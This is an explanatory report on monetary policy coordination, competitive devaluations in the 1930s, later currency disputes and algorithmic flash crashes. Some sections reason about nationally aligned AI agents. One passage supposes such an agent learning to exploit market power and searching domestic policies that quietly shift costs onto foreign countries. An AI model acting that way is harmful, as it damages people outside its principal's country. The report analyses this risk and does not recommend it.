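This reassurance is limited for exchange rates, trade rules and payments, because Obstfeld and Rogoff list excess volatility, protectionism and the cost of making payments in several currencies among the things their model leaves out. Much of the purpose of international public goods is to address these problems. The central banks in the model also keep to announced rules, so they cannot use surprise policy changes to shift the *terms of trade*, the price of a country's exports relative to its imports. The model therefore does not cover an agent that chooses a new policy every day.

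Other monetary theorists have questioned the result. Canzoneri, Cumby and Diba found larger gains from cooperation in a model with more varied industries, although these were still negligible compared with the losses from business cycles. Benigno and Benigno stressed that selfish policy is harmless only under restrictive conditions.

The most substantial reply is *The Elusive Gains from Nationally Oriented Monetary Policy* (Bodenstein, Corsetti and Guerrieri, 2024), which uses the same family of models but lets countries build up debts to one another. It simulates 1,000 possible histories of the world economy, each 250 periods long, and measures at the end of each what would be lost if the two countries stopped cooperating.

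In the model, a country acting in its own interest tightens monetary policy. This strengthens its currency, so residents can buy cheap imports and work less. A creditor country has a stronger incentive to do this because its people already consume a lot and value extra leisure more than extra goods. When both countries tighten, the effects on the exchange rate largely cancel and the world produces too little. The loss grows with the square of the debt between the countries. If one owes the other almost nothing, the loss is negligible, which agrees with Obstfeld and Rogoff. With large debts, it can be several times the cost of business cycles. Economists usually find that cost to be small in such models, so the loss need not be catastrophic, but it is too large to ignore.

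Trade in financial assets matters more here than trade in goods. When Bodenstein and colleagues removed it, the gains from cooperation nearly disappeared. When they let one country issue the currency in which everyone trades and borrows, that country was much more tempted to stop cooperating, because it could reduce the real value of its debts. They warn that lenders would probably soon demand higher interest from a country that exploited this privilege.

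The two results are more compatible than the titles suggest. Coordination matters little in a balanced world and more when international debts are large, as they have been since the 1990s. But both results come from theoretical models, and the models differ even on whether a selfish country would want a stronger or weaker currency. In the main model of Bodenstein and colleagues, it would want a stronger one. They note that in a model by Bergin and Corsetti, which has two industries per country, it would want a weaker one, which is the more familiar result. The history of the 1930s is better evidence about devaluation than either model.

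Bodenstein and colleagues' findings on central bank mandates also bear directly on how a government might instruct an AI agent. Most central banks aim to keep inflation and output near target rather than to maximise national welfare. In the model, two central banks with this narrow job come very close to full cooperation, losing only 0.03% of consumption when they give output a heavy weight. But each country could do better for itself by switching to the wider goal of national welfare, whatever the other did. If both switch, both end up worse off than if neither had.

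### What an AI optimizer would change

None of these economists modelled an AI agent, so the rest of this section is inference from their assumptions. An AI agent that serves one country could plausibly change four things. Some of these changes would increase the damage to shared goods, and others would reduce it.

An AI agent that serves one country might exploit market power that officials leave unused. Large economies act as price-takers mainly out of habit, because of their mandates, or because they have promised to. In 2013, for example, the G7 countries declared that they would not target exchange rates. An agent trained in a simulated economy where its own trades moved prices would learn to use that power if doing so raised its score, even if nobody told it to harm foreigners. The country's size would still limit this power, so an agent serving Iceland could not control world interest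 rates.

The wording of the agent's objective would matter a great deal. Hinterlang and Tänzer's interest-rate agent ignored foreign countries, but its objective resembles the narrow mandate that does little harm in Bodenstein and colleagues' model. That model, however, gives output much more weight. A government that replaced "keep inflation and output on target" with "serve the national interest" might unknowingly remove a restraint on harming other countries.

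An agent might also **find new policy instruments**. If no country could influence world prices, this would help, because a government with better instruments could solve its own problems without burdening its neighbours. But new instruments also give a country with market power more ways to use that power. Korinek shows that if treaties take away tariffs and capital controls, such a country has reason to distort its domestic policies instead. For example, a borrowing country might delay public spending to lower the interest rate it pays. An agent could search thousands of tax rules, product standards and spending schedules for those that shift prices abroad, and each would have a respectable domestic purpose.

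The other two changes concern how well a government pursues its own interest. Real officials do this imperfectly. They may stop short of the selfish choice out of caution or bureaucratic delay, care a little about foreigners, or underestimate the damage. The table applies each of these departures to all four countries in the earlier example, using the same invented numbers.

| How the four countries choose | Total depreciation | Result for each |
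|---|---|---|
| Fully selfish and well informed | 4 | −4 |
| Halfway to the selfish equilibrium | 2 | −1 |
| Selfish, but foreigners count for a tenth | 2.8 | −1.9 |
| Selfish, but notice only half the damage | 8 | −16 |
| Total restraint | 0 | 0 |

If officials now stop halfway to the selfish best response, agents that come closer to it would raise each country's loss from 1 to 4. If officials give foreigners a tenth of the weight they give their own citizens, removing that weight would roughly double the loss. Korinek and Balwit's worry about losing officials' informal restraint is therefore serious, since even weak norms can prevent a lot of harm.

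Each government would have a reason to adopt such an agent first. Suppose all four countries start halfway, with a loss of 1 each, and one of them hands the decision to an optimizer, which chooses a depreciation of 2.5. The other three countries' results fall to about −5.3 each, but the adopting government would see only that the agent had improved its own country's result from −1 to 0.

The fourth, more hopeful change is that an agent may **identify longer-term harm that officials ignore**, perhaps because an election is near or the damage takes years to appear. In the table, countries that notice only half the damage lose 16 each, and full information would cut that loss to 4. An agent could also predict that abusing a dominant currency would eventually make borrowing more expensive. This works only if the agent's objective covers those later years.

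Foresight alone cannot eliminate the loss, because a perfectly informed selfish country still ignores the harm it does to the other three. To do better, it would need a reason to expect that its restraint will lead the others to show restraint later, which is impossible in a one-round game.

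## What did competitive devaluation do to the monetary system?

Between 1931 and 1936 most large economies devalued their currencies, one after another, and each government could see what the others had done before it chose. Countries that devalued recovered sooner, and the direct harm to their neighbours was probably modest. Much of the lasting damage came from how other countries defended the old value of their currencies. The evidence supports only part of the usual account, in which every country tried to take exports from its neighbours, the neighbours retaliated, and all of them ended up poorer.

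### From the pound to the franc

Before the crisis, most major currencies were on the gold standard. Each government promised to exchange its money for gold at a fixed price, which also fixed the exchange rates between currencies. American law set the price at $20.67 an ounce and required the Federal Reserve to hold gold worth 40% of the currency it issued, as Richardson, Komai and Gou explain in *Roosevelt's Gold Program*. When gold began to leave a country, its central bank had to raise interest rates to draw it back, even in a slump.

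In the summer of 1931 the banking collapse that had started in Austria reached Germany. Eichengreen and Irwin (2009), in *The Slide to Protectionism in the Great Depression*, explain that Germany did not devalue because it owed war reparations in dollars of fixed gold content, so a cheaper mark would have increased the debt in marks, and because Germans still remembered the hyperinflation of the early 1920s. The government kept the mark's official value and imposed exchange controls, which restrict who may buy foreign currency and for what purpose. British banks could no longer recover their loans to Germany, and the Bank of England lost gold.

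Britain left the gold standard in September 1931, and by the end of the year the pound had lost about 30% against the currencies still on gold. The Scandinavian countries followed within days and Japan in December. As many as twenty countries left in all.

The countries that stayed on gold now had to compete with cheaper goods from those that had devalued. Bouscasse (2021), in *Canst Thou Beggar Thy Neighbour?*, digitised American import records to measure the effect. Compared with French goods, British goods became 13% cheaper in dollars after a devaluation of 28%, and Americans bought 26% more of them.

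Countries still on the gold standard also lost gold. Central banks that held pounds had just suffered a large loss, so they exchanged both pounds and dollars for gold, in case the dollar was devalued next. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates to stop the outflow, which pushed up rates in other gold-standard countries during a depression.

Twelve countries introduced exchange controls in September and October 1931 alone. France put a 15% surcharge on British goods, the Netherlands raised its duties by 25%, and Germany prepared "equalizing" tariffs against countries with cheaper currencies. Over the following year the volume of world trade fell by 16%.

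In early 1933, foreigners who feared a devaluation of the dollar and Americans who distrusted their banks withdrew gold until the Federal Reserve Bank of New York could no longer pay it out. President Roosevelt formally suspended the gold standard on 20 April. From October the government pushed the dollar down by buying gold at rising prices. It mainly wanted to return the prices of crops such as wheat and cotton to their 1926 level, which would relieve farmers and other debtors.

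The devaluation ended in January 1934 with a new gold price of $35 an ounce, which left the dollar with 59% of its old gold value. The motive was partly competitive, since Roosevelt said he also wanted to protect American trade against "depreciated foreign currencies", according to *Gold Reserve Act of 1934* by Richardson, Komai and Gou. The American gold stock rose from $3.9 billion to $8.1 billion during 1934, according to BNN Bloomberg. The higher price would account for about $2.7 billion of that increase, and new gold for the rest.

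By 1935 the pound and the dollar were each worth 59% of their 1929 gold value, so neither Britain nor the United States had a lasting price advantage over the other. But devaluation had freed both countries from having to keep money tight.

France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Switzerland, known as the gold bloc, kept their currencies tied to gold. They tried to compete by forcing down wages and prices, and they limited imports with quotas. Belgium devalued in March 1935. In France, each political crisis led investors to expect a devaluation and move their gold abroad. By 1936 the French government wanted to devalue, but it feared that Britain and the United States would match the devaluation and cancel its benefit.

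In the memorandum *Recent Developments in International Monetary Relations* (1936), Lauchlin Currie, an economist at the Federal Reserve, described what each country wanted. France needed an assurance that the pound and the dollar would not follow the franc down. A cheaper franc did not threaten the United States, which traded little with France and had more gold than it could comfortably manage, but a cheaper pound would have. Britain thought the franc was overvalued and hoped that France would relax its import quotas.

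On 25 September 1936 Britain, France and the United States published nearly identical statements, which became known as the Tripartite Agreement. Britain and the United States accepted a lower franc, and all three promised to avoid competitive depreciation. Between July and 20 October the franc fell 29.7% against the dollar and 27.8% against the pound. Switzerland and the Netherlands devalued too. The agreement set no exchange rates, and each government kept the right to put "internal prosperity" first.

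### Did the devaluations beggar the neighbours?

Besides shifting demand to the devaluing country's cheaper goods, a devaluation lets that country's central bank create more money, because each ounce of gold is now worth more in local currency. Eichengreen and Sachs (1984), in *Exchange Rates and Economic Recovery in the 1930s*, showed that neighbours may gain or lose, depending on what the central bank does with this freedom. Under the gold standard,

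money = (gold held × price of gold) ÷ cover ratio

where the cover ratio is the share of the money that gold backs. As an invented example, suppose a central bank holds 100 ounces at £4 an ounce and keeps a cover ratio of 40%. It can issue £1,000. If the government raises the price of gold to £6, the same gold supports £1,500.

If the bank issues the extra £500, interest rates fall at home, and investors look for better returns abroad. Gold may then flow to other countries, which can loosen their own monetary policy. The benefit to them may even outweigh their lost sales. If the bank instead leaves the money supply at £1,000, people need more money as the economy recovers, and gold comes in from abroad to provide it. The neighbours then lose both customers and gold. In Eichengreen and Sachs's model, a devaluation can raise output abroad only if the devaluing country loses gold, although losing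 gold does not guarantee this.

They then compared ten European countries between 1929 and 1935. The table shows the 1935 figures their fitted equations predict for a country that kept its gold parity and for one that devalued as much as Britain.

| 1935 level (1929 = 100) | Kept its parity | Devalued as much as Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 85 | 113 |
| Export volume | 64 | 95 |
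| Wages relative to wholesale prices | 138 | 111 |
| Gold reserves | 60 | 134 |

Devaluation made production more profitable by raising prices relative to wages. But the devaluing countries also gained gold, so Eichengreen and Sachs concluded that their policies hurt their neighbours. They did not conclude that these countries should have held back, but they criticised governments for devaluing sporadically and for leaving some major economies out. If all countries had devalued together and issued the extra money, interest rates would have fallen everywhere without any country becoming cheaper than another.

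Ten countries are a small sample, and those that devalued may have differed from the rest in other ways. Eichengreen and Sachs replied that a country's choice depended largely on its experience of inflation in the 1920s. France had lived through a frightening inflation and held on to the gold standard, while Britain had not and left it more readily.

Bouscasse also pointed out that the comparison shows Britain did better than France, but not whether Britain rose or France fell. To find out, he first compared countries that devalued in 1931 with countries that held out until 1936. He also measured how forward exchange rates, the prices agreed today for currency delivered later, moved when newspapers published news about devaluation. These sudden changes are less likely to reflect the general state of the economy. By the first method, a 30% devaluation raised industrial production by 6% over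 three years, relative to countries that did not devalue. By the second, it raised production by 14%.

Bouscasse then built a model of the world economy that matched these results and used it to simulate half the world devaluing by 30%. Output in the other half dipped slightly for a few quarters and then recovered. The devaluing countries became more competitive, but they also spent more. In the historical data, countries that devalued did not cut their imports, and after a few years they imported more than the countries that stayed on gold. The latest version of the paper, Bouscasse (2026), calls devaluation "a potent stimulus, not a zero-sum game".

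*Competitive devaluations in the 1930s* (Ljungberg, 2024) studied the trade of fourteen industrialised countries and found that beggar-thy-neighbour effects were "few and temporary". *The Ends of 27 Big Depressions* (Ellison, Lee and O'Rourke, 2024) found that people expected higher inflation after their country left gold. This supports the monetary explanation, since expected inflation lowers the real cost of borrowing.

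Bouscasse's estimate of the harm abroad is less certain than his estimate of the gain at home, because it depends on the model. The basic version assumes that a devaluing central bank increases the money supply in proportion to the devaluation, but Eichengreen and Sachs's figures for gold suggest that central banks were more cautious. Under different assumptions about trade, output in the other countries falls by about 5%, although that version fits the data poorly. Bouscasse also cites evidence that American cities exporting to the devaluing countries lost business in 1931. The other countries probably suffered, but by much less than the devaluing countries gained.

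### The damage to trade and trust

These estimates leave out much of the devaluations' effect on trade policy. A country on gold could not cut interest rates without losing gold, and most governments thought they had to balance their budgets. Restricting imports was one of the few remaining ways to protect jobs and reserves. Eichengreen and Irwin therefore expected countries that stayed on gold to raise more trade barriers than countries that left it.

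Eichengreen and Irwin compared changes in average tariffs and in the gold value of currencies between 1928 and 1935, for a core group of 21 countries and a wider group of 40. Countries that kept their gold parity raised tariffs more. To check that protectionist countries had not simply preferred gold, they used a country's inflation in the early 1920s and whether it had an international financial centre to predict whether it would stay on gold. The link between keeping gold parity and raising tariffs remained.

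Other barriers followed the same pattern. Among the eight countries with data, those in the gold bloc applied quotas to a larger share of their imports than those in Britain's currency group did. Countries with exchange controls cut their imports by about 23% more than the change in their national output would predict.

Britain was an exception. It imposed a general tariff of 10% in February 1932, even though leaving the gold standard had already removed much of the economic case for one. The Conservatives had wanted a tariff for decades and had just gained power. The government also feared that foreigners would keep withdrawing money from London.

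*Currency devaluations and beggar-my-neighbour penalties* (Albers, 2019) shows that protection was partly retaliation, not just the substitute for looser money that Eichengreen and Irwin's explanation suggests. Gold bloc countries aimed many of their new barriers at the countries that had devalued. Albers estimates that this discrimination alone cut the gold bloc's imports from those countries by 16 to 22%, about as much as a modern regional trade agreement increases trade. Britain and France exchanged restrictions for years. The devaluing countries therefore lost some of the export sales they had gained.

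Some losses fell on everyone. *Relaxing the External Constraint*, a study of Europe in the 1930s, found that exchange rates became more variable and harder to predict, which made prices a less reliable guide for traders. By 1937, 12% of world trade went through clearing arrangements, in which two countries offset their purchases from each other instead of paying in a currency either could spend elsewhere.

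The monetary system also lost the trust that had allowed it to economise on gold. In the 1920s central banks had accepted pounds and dollars as reserves because they believed they could convert them into gold. After 1931 it was prudent for each central bank to hold gold instead. But when they all did, the world's gold could support less money, and interest rates were higher than they would otherwise have been. Trust in reserve currencies was like a common-pool resource, and each central bank that protected itself by switching to gold left less of it for the others.

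By the end of 1936 the major countries had all devalued, leaving exchange rates roughly where they had started and central banks free to loosen monetary policy. Devaluing together in 1931 could have achieved the same result, but according to Eichengreen and Irwin, a joint plan was impossible at the start because governments disagreed about what was wrong. Countries that remembered inflation saw looser money as a danger, while others saw it as the cure.

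### Currency disputes since 2010

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve created money to buy bonds, a policy called quantitative easing. This lowers long-term interest rates and tends to weaken the currency. In September 2010, Brazil's finance minister, Guido Mantega, said the world was in an "international currency war". Similar complaints followed when the European Central Bank adopted the policy in 2015.

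The research on the 1930s partly answers Mantega. Quantitative easing combines a weaker currency with looser money, the form of devaluation most likely to help neighbours. But cheap credit from abroad helps only a country that wants more spending. Almost every country needed looser money in the 1930s, whereas in 2010 Brazil's economy was growing quickly and its government was worried about too much foreign money coming in.

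Governments settled on a rule based on intent. In February 2013, the G7 pledged not to target exchange rates, but left its members free to use monetary policy for domestic goals. A few days later, the G20, which includes Brazil and China, promised to refrain from competitive devaluation. A central bank may therefore weaken its currency as a side effect of fighting a recession, but not to win exports. The two policies can move the exchange rate by the same amount, so outsiders have to guess the motive.

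Accusations of currency manipulation are therefore hard to settle. The US Treasury named China a manipulator in August 2019 and withdrew the label in January 2020, two days before the countries signed a trade deal. The timing suggests the label was partly a bargaining tool.

Currency intervention is common. In Central Banking's survey *Trends in reserve management 2026* (2026), which closed in early March, 47 of 94 central banks said they had bought or sold currency to influence the market in the previous year. Outside the euro area, the figure was 47 of 80. The share was highest in Asia and the Pacific, at 75%. Seven of the twelve respondents with the largest reserves had intervened.

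Most of this does not look like competitive devaluation. A central bank that wants a weaker currency sells it, but just three of the 47 had only sold their own. Ten had only bought, which supports the currency's value, and 34 had done both. Those that explained their reasons said they wanted to calm volatile markets. In October 2025 the US Treasury bought pesos to support Argentina's currency. The survey is weak evidence about motives, however, because its respondents are anonymous and describe their own conduct, and a bank that traded in both directions may have sold far more than it bought.

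AI plays a small but growing part in the same departments. In the survey, 17.5% of reserve managers used it, up from 11.4% a year earlier. Some respondents who thought adopting AI slowly would put them at a disadvantage considered it essential for algorithmic trading. The survey does not link AI to any intervention.

### Would AI agents repeat the 1930s?

No AI agent has operated in conditions like those of the 1930s, so what follows is inference. Suppose each government in 1931 had used a state-aligned AI agent whose objective was to raise national output.

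**Mistaken doctrine** would probably have done less harm if an AI agent had served each nation. The gold bloc hurt itself by staying on gold, and an agent that could compare policies freely would have noticed that Britain, which had left, was recovering and France was not. After a devaluation, such an agent would also have been more willing than central banks were to issue extra money, because that would have raised output at home. Neighbours would then have lost less gold. In this case, pursuing self-interest more effectively would also have helped other countries.

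But the French government of 1932 would probably have asked the agent to defend the franc rather than raise output, and the agent would have looked for more effective quotas and controls. An agent told to build up gold reserves would have tightened credit, like the central banks in Hamada's model. Removing the doctrine from officials' daily decisions does not help if they write it into the agent's objective.

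Some selfish choices in the 1930s were correct. A central bank that expected the pound to fall was right to sell its pounds, and the last to sell took the largest loss. A better forecaster would have sold earlier. After each devaluation, investors looked for the next country likely to devalue and moved their money out of it. AI agents managing a nation's reserves would have reason to do the same, and they could act within minutes.

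Retaliation is harder to predict. Some of the French measures against Britain protected French gold and jobs, but anger may have played a larger part in others. A selfish agent would have no reason to punish Britain out of anger, but it would still retaliate if it expected this to deter further devaluations or win a concession.

More capable agents would not by themselves solve the lack of coordination. An agent serving one country in 1931 might have worked out that a joint devaluation was best for that country, but it would have needed the other governments to agree, and some of them would have given their agents a different goal.

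The Tripartite Agreement shows that self-interested governments can reach such a bargain. France sought agreement from Britain and the United States before it devalued, and both had their own reasons to accept. From October 1936, the three governments sold one another gold at prices they could change within 24 hours. A country that bought a partner's currency to steady the market could quickly exchange it for gold, so it took little risk and did not have to trust the partner for long. AI agents might shorten that period further and propose a deal before a crisis forces one.

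AI agents might also make a promise about intentions easier to check. The 2013 pledges depend on motives that officials can hide, whereas a government can write down its agent's objective and show it to other governments. That would help only if those governments could confirm that the agent they inspected was the one in use.

Even a successful bargain of this kind may not stabilize exchange rates. The franc kept falling after the agreement, from 105 to the pound in 1936 to 179 in May 1938, but Britain and the United States accepted the fall and stayed in the pact.

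## What do flash crashes show about algorithms that react to one another?

The devaluations of the 1930s spread from country to country over five years, whereas trading algorithms have repeatedly set off unintended chains of selling that ended within minutes. In a *flash crash*, a price falls very fast and largely recovers within minutes or hours, with no news that explains the size of the fall. Sudden rises of the same kind also occur. These episodes are the best record from real markets of what can happen when automated systems with narrow goals respond to one another.

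### The crash of 6 May 2010

The best-documented flash crash began in the market for the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Investors use it to bet on the whole American stock market or to insure against a fall. At the time, each contract was worth about $50,000.

Investors were already nervous that day about government debt in Europe. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. Staff at two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), later reconstructed what followed. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the regulators' timeline and adds its own analysis.

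The company used an algorithm set to sell at 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price or speed. An earlier sale of the same size had taken more than five hours. This one took about 20 minutes, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

Some of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms that use computers to trade in fractions of a second and rarely hold anything for long. They built up about 3,300 contracts and then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. With few other buyers left, they increasingly traded with one another. In about 15 seconds just before the low point, they traded 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings, which the regulators compared to passing a hot potato.

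All this trading counted as volume, so the algorithm sold faster, as CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes. Under the 9% rule, such a loop could sustain itself if contracts changed hands often enough. If each contract the algorithm sells is traded five times in the next minute, the algorithm sells another 0.45 of a contract (9% of 5), and the effect fades. If each is traded 20 times, it sells another 1.8, and the effect grows. The tipping point is about 11 trades per contract. Nobody has shown that the real market crossed it, since much of the volume was unrelated to this sale, but nothing in the rule prevented it.

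Meanwhile buyers withdrew. By 2:45:28 the standing offers to buy E-minis covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number that morning. The price had fallen 5.1% in 13 minutes. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price stabilised, and over the next 23 minutes it rose by 6.4%.

The trouble had already spread to individual shares, where buyers had also become scarce. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. Many of the orders came from ordinary investors. By 3:08 most securities had returned to normal prices. The Dow Jones index of leading American shares fell by nearly 1,000 points but recovered to close 348 points down.

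### What the fast traders did

Many people blamed high-frequency traders for the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues tested this claim using confidential records that identified the account behind every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before it. Of the 15,422 accounts that traded on the day of the crash, they classed 16 as high-frequency traders and 179 as market makers, slower firms that also make money by buying and reselling quickly.

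The 16 accounts did not start the crash. Their combined position rarely exceeded 4,000 contracts, far smaller than the sale of 75,000, and their share of trading was lower on 6 May (29%) than on the previous days (34%). On those earlier days, they bought about 32 more contracts in a second when the price rose one step than in a second when it didn't move, and they sold when it fell. Kirilenko and colleagues found almost no statistically significant change in this pattern as prices collapsed on 6 May.

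Yet the same behaviour made the crash worse. High-frequency traders often notice that a price is about to move and take the last few contracts at the old price before slower traders can. This only speeds up small price changes on a calm day, but during a sell-off it removes the remaining buyers' offers just as other sellers need them. A government that tested an AI agent only in calm markets could therefore miss its most harmful behaviour, even if the agent never changed.

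What triggered the crash is still disputed. Several traders told Euromoney, in *Securities trading*, that the fund's sale was not the cause. In April 2015 the US Department of Justice charged a trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, with fraud and market manipulation. Just before the crash, he had used algorithms to place thousands of E-mini orders that he planned to cancel, according to Encyclopedia.pub. Such orders mislead other traders about supply and demand. These accounts are compatible with the regulators' broader conclusion, reprinted by the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010), that interacting algorithms can quickly erode liquidity (the ability to trade without moving the price much) and that heavy trading is not a reliable sign of liquidity.

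### Government bonds and currencies

The American government bond market, one of the largest in the world, had a similar episode on 15 October 2014. Between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m. in New York, the yield on ten-year Treasury bonds fell by 0.16 percentage points and then rebounded. A joint investigation by five American agencies found no clear trigger, although weak retail sales figures had come out an hour earlier. High-speed trading firms did more than half of the trading. Banks that deal in the bonds protected themselves by offering worse prices or trading less. The yield moved within a range of 0.37 points that day but closed only 0.06 points below its opening level.

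Shortly after midnight in London on 7 October 2016, sterling fell by about 9% against the dollar, from $1.26 to as low as $1.15, and then recovered to $1.24, according to The Independent. One phase of the fall lasted only about eight seconds, according to Pound Sterling Live's *Flash crash of the Pound*.

A working group of central bankers investigated for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). Its report, BIS's *The sterling 'flash event' of 7 October 2016* (2017), put much of the blame on the hour. Most sterling dealers were asleep, so even moderate selling could move the price. It also pointed to two kinds of selling that follow mechanically from a fall:

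- **Stop-loss orders** tell a broker or a computer to sell once the price reaches a set level.
- **Options hedging** arises when a bank has promised to buy pounds later at a fixed price. As the pound falls, the bank is more likely to have to keep that promise at a loss, so it sells pounds now to protect itself.

The Chicago Mercantile Exchange also halted trading in its sterling futures, with a worse result than the pause in 2010. Currency trading continued elsewhere, and many dealers used the futures price as a guide for their own prices. Without it, some stopped offering to trade, and the working group concluded that the halt had probably contributed to the shortage of buyers. A safeguard that covers only one of several connected markets can cause problems in the others.

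Human traders contributed to the problem too. In *Market Functioning*, a Bank of England speech, Salmon (2017) cited the BIS report's finding that human and automated traders both withdrew when prices began to swing. According to Central Banking's *BoE paper scrutinises 2016 sterling flash crash*, a later Bank of England staff paper found that there were a great many trades, most of them small, and that the later price drops were abnormal.

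On 3 January 2019 the yen rose by roughly 4% against the US dollar within minutes, and by more against the Australian dollar. Japan was on holiday and New York had closed for the day. Apple had just cut its sales forecast, which made investors want safer currencies. Many Japanese savers had bet against the yen with borrowed money. As the yen rose, their brokers automatically closed those bets by buying yen, which pushed it up further.

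| Episode | Largest fast move | Length | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| US shares, 2010 | E-mini down 5.1% | 36 minutes, with recovery | E-mini near its earlier price; Dow 348 points lower on the day |
| US Treasury bonds, 2014 | Ten-year yield down 0.16 points | 12 minutes, with rebound | Yield 0.06 points lower at the close |
| Sterling, 2016 | Down about 9% | Minutes | About two cents of an eleven-cent fall |
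| Yen, 2019 | Up about 4% against the dollar | Minutes | Most of the rise gone within two days |

The daily changes in the last column include ordinary trading, so they overstate the crashes' lasting effects. Few large institutions were harmed. BBC News' *No single factor behind sterling flash crash, BIS says* reports that traders had no significant losses from the 2016 crash.

### When a fall feeds on itself

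In each episode some traders bought or sold because the price had just moved, and their trades moved it again. Whether such a loop fades or grows depends on two quantities. Let S be the amount that traders together sell after each 1% fall, and D the amount of selling that pushes the price down by 1%. D is large in a liquid market and small in a thin one. Each fall then causes a further fall g times as large, where

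g = S ÷ D

If g is below 1, each round is smaller than the last, and the total fall approaches the first fall divided by (1 − g). If g is above 1, each round is larger than the last.

In this invented example, a currency's price has just dropped by 1% and S is £200 million. During busy hours D is £400 million, so g is 0.5 and the total fall approaches 2%. At night D is £160 million, so g is 1.25. In the last column below, D starts at £400 million but shrinks by a quarter each round as dealers become frightened.

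| Round | Busy hours | Night | Busy hours, dealers withdrawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00% | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| 2 | 0.50% | 1.25% | 0.67% |
| 3 | 0.25% | 1.56% | 0.59% |
| 4 | 0.13% | 1.95% | 0.70% |
| 5 | 0.06% | 2.44% | 1.11% |
| 6 | 0.03% | 3.05% | 2.34% |
| Total | 1.97% | 11.26% | 6.41% |

In the last column, g has reached 0.89 after three rounds and is about to pass 1. The falls are still getting smaller at that point, so a supervisor might reasonably decide to wait. This may be how a crash can begin in the middle of the day in a market as large as the one for Treasury bonds.

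Similar strategies matter because S measures sales minus purchases. If ten trading programs each sell £20 million after a 1% fall, S is the £200 million above. If three of them bought £20 million each instead, S would be only £80 million. Even at night, g would then be 0.5 and the total fall would stay below 2%. Replacing ten different programs with ten copies of the best one could make the market less stable, even if every owner got a better program.

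Speed determines whether anyone can intervene. If each round takes two seconds, the night-time fall reaches 11% in about 12 seconds. A person who needs five minutes to understand what is happening would be far too late to prevent it. If each round took a day, officials could discuss the fall, telephone their counterparts abroad and look for buyers.

The loop cannot grow forever, because sellers run out of things to sell and a low enough price attracts buyers who plan to hold. In 2010, these longer-term investors bought a net total of more than 110,000 E-minis during the 23-minute recovery. They were slower than the algorithms, so the price had to fall a long way before enough of them started buying.

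An AI agent that managed a country's currency reserves could raise or lower g. If its task were to protect the value of the reserves, it might sell a falling currency before others did, which would add to S. If its task were to keep the country's exchange rate steady, it might buy the country's currency when its price fell too far, which would reduce S. In either case, the agent would be serving one nation and would not need to be hostile to another.

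### Have AI agents caused a crash?

As of early December 2026, investigators have not publicly traced any flash crash to AI agents. The algorithms of 2010 to 2019 followed fixed rules or fairly simple statistical models, and today's trading firms have been slow to hand decisions to more independent systems. Traders told Risk.net in November 2026 that agentic trading was "a long way off", citing the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships (St. Clair, 2026, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*). These traders have an interest in saying so, since the agents would take their jobs, but regulators largely agree with them.

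A survey that the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority published in October 2026 shows how far financial firms have gone. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the answers to the full survey were:

| Type of AI agent in use | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Supports decisions that people make | 80% |
| Acts within defined restrictions | 46% |
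| Acts with conditional autonomy | 22% |
| Acts with broad autonomy | 2% |

The survey covers financial services in general, so it may count a bank's customer-service agent the same as one that trades bonds. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, thinks the most important financial functions still make limited use of agents.

The closest recent parallel was slower than a flash crash. In the second half of 2026, French government bond yields rose, partly because of political uncertainty. Hedge funds that had borrowed heavily to buy the bonds reduced their positions, which seems to have pushed yields up further, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026). Many of these funds follow similar strategies in several countries at once, but the trouble did not spread far beyond France, and British government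 bonds traded normally. The report does not connect the episode with AI agents, but the episode shows that similar strategies can amplify a fall in bond prices without causing an international crisis.

### Would AI traders follow the herd?

The most direct experiment so far is fairly reassuring. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Federal Reserve economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee had large language models play a trading game that other researchers had earlier run with finance professionals. Players take turns to buy an asset, sell it or do nothing. Each player sees the price, what earlier players did, and a private hint about the asset's value that is right more often than not.

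In the basic game, the price already reflects earlier trades. If the first three players bought, the asset is now more expensive, so a fourth player gains nothing by copying them. Players do best by following their own hints. The models did this more often than the professionals had, and they imitated others less. Hansen and Lee concluded that AI advice might lead to fewer of the price bubbles that crowds create.

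They also tried versions in which copying could be profitable, because earlier trades contained information that the price did not yet reflect. When explicitly guided to maximise profit, the models could be led to follow the crowd. A state-aligned optimizer would also be instructed to pursue one objective as well as it can, so this version of the game may be more relevant to it than the basic one. Such herding can help prices reflect what traders know, but it can still make everyone sell at once.

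The reassuring result also covers only imitation, which is one way for traders to act alike. Each player in the game gets a separate hint, so players who ignore one another will often make different choices. Real AI agents may read the same news, learn from the same data and run on the same few models, so they could all sell at the same moment without paying attention to one another. The game, in which players take turns, also leaves out the scarce buyers and rapid feedback that made the real crashes so severe.

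Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, raised this second problem in a speech in Milan on 16 November 2026. He warned that traders who use a few models with overlapping training data could respond to new information in similar ways, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). A flaw shared by the models, or false information fed to them, could then disrupt the whole market. Barr acknowledged that generative AI was not yet widely used for autonomous trading.

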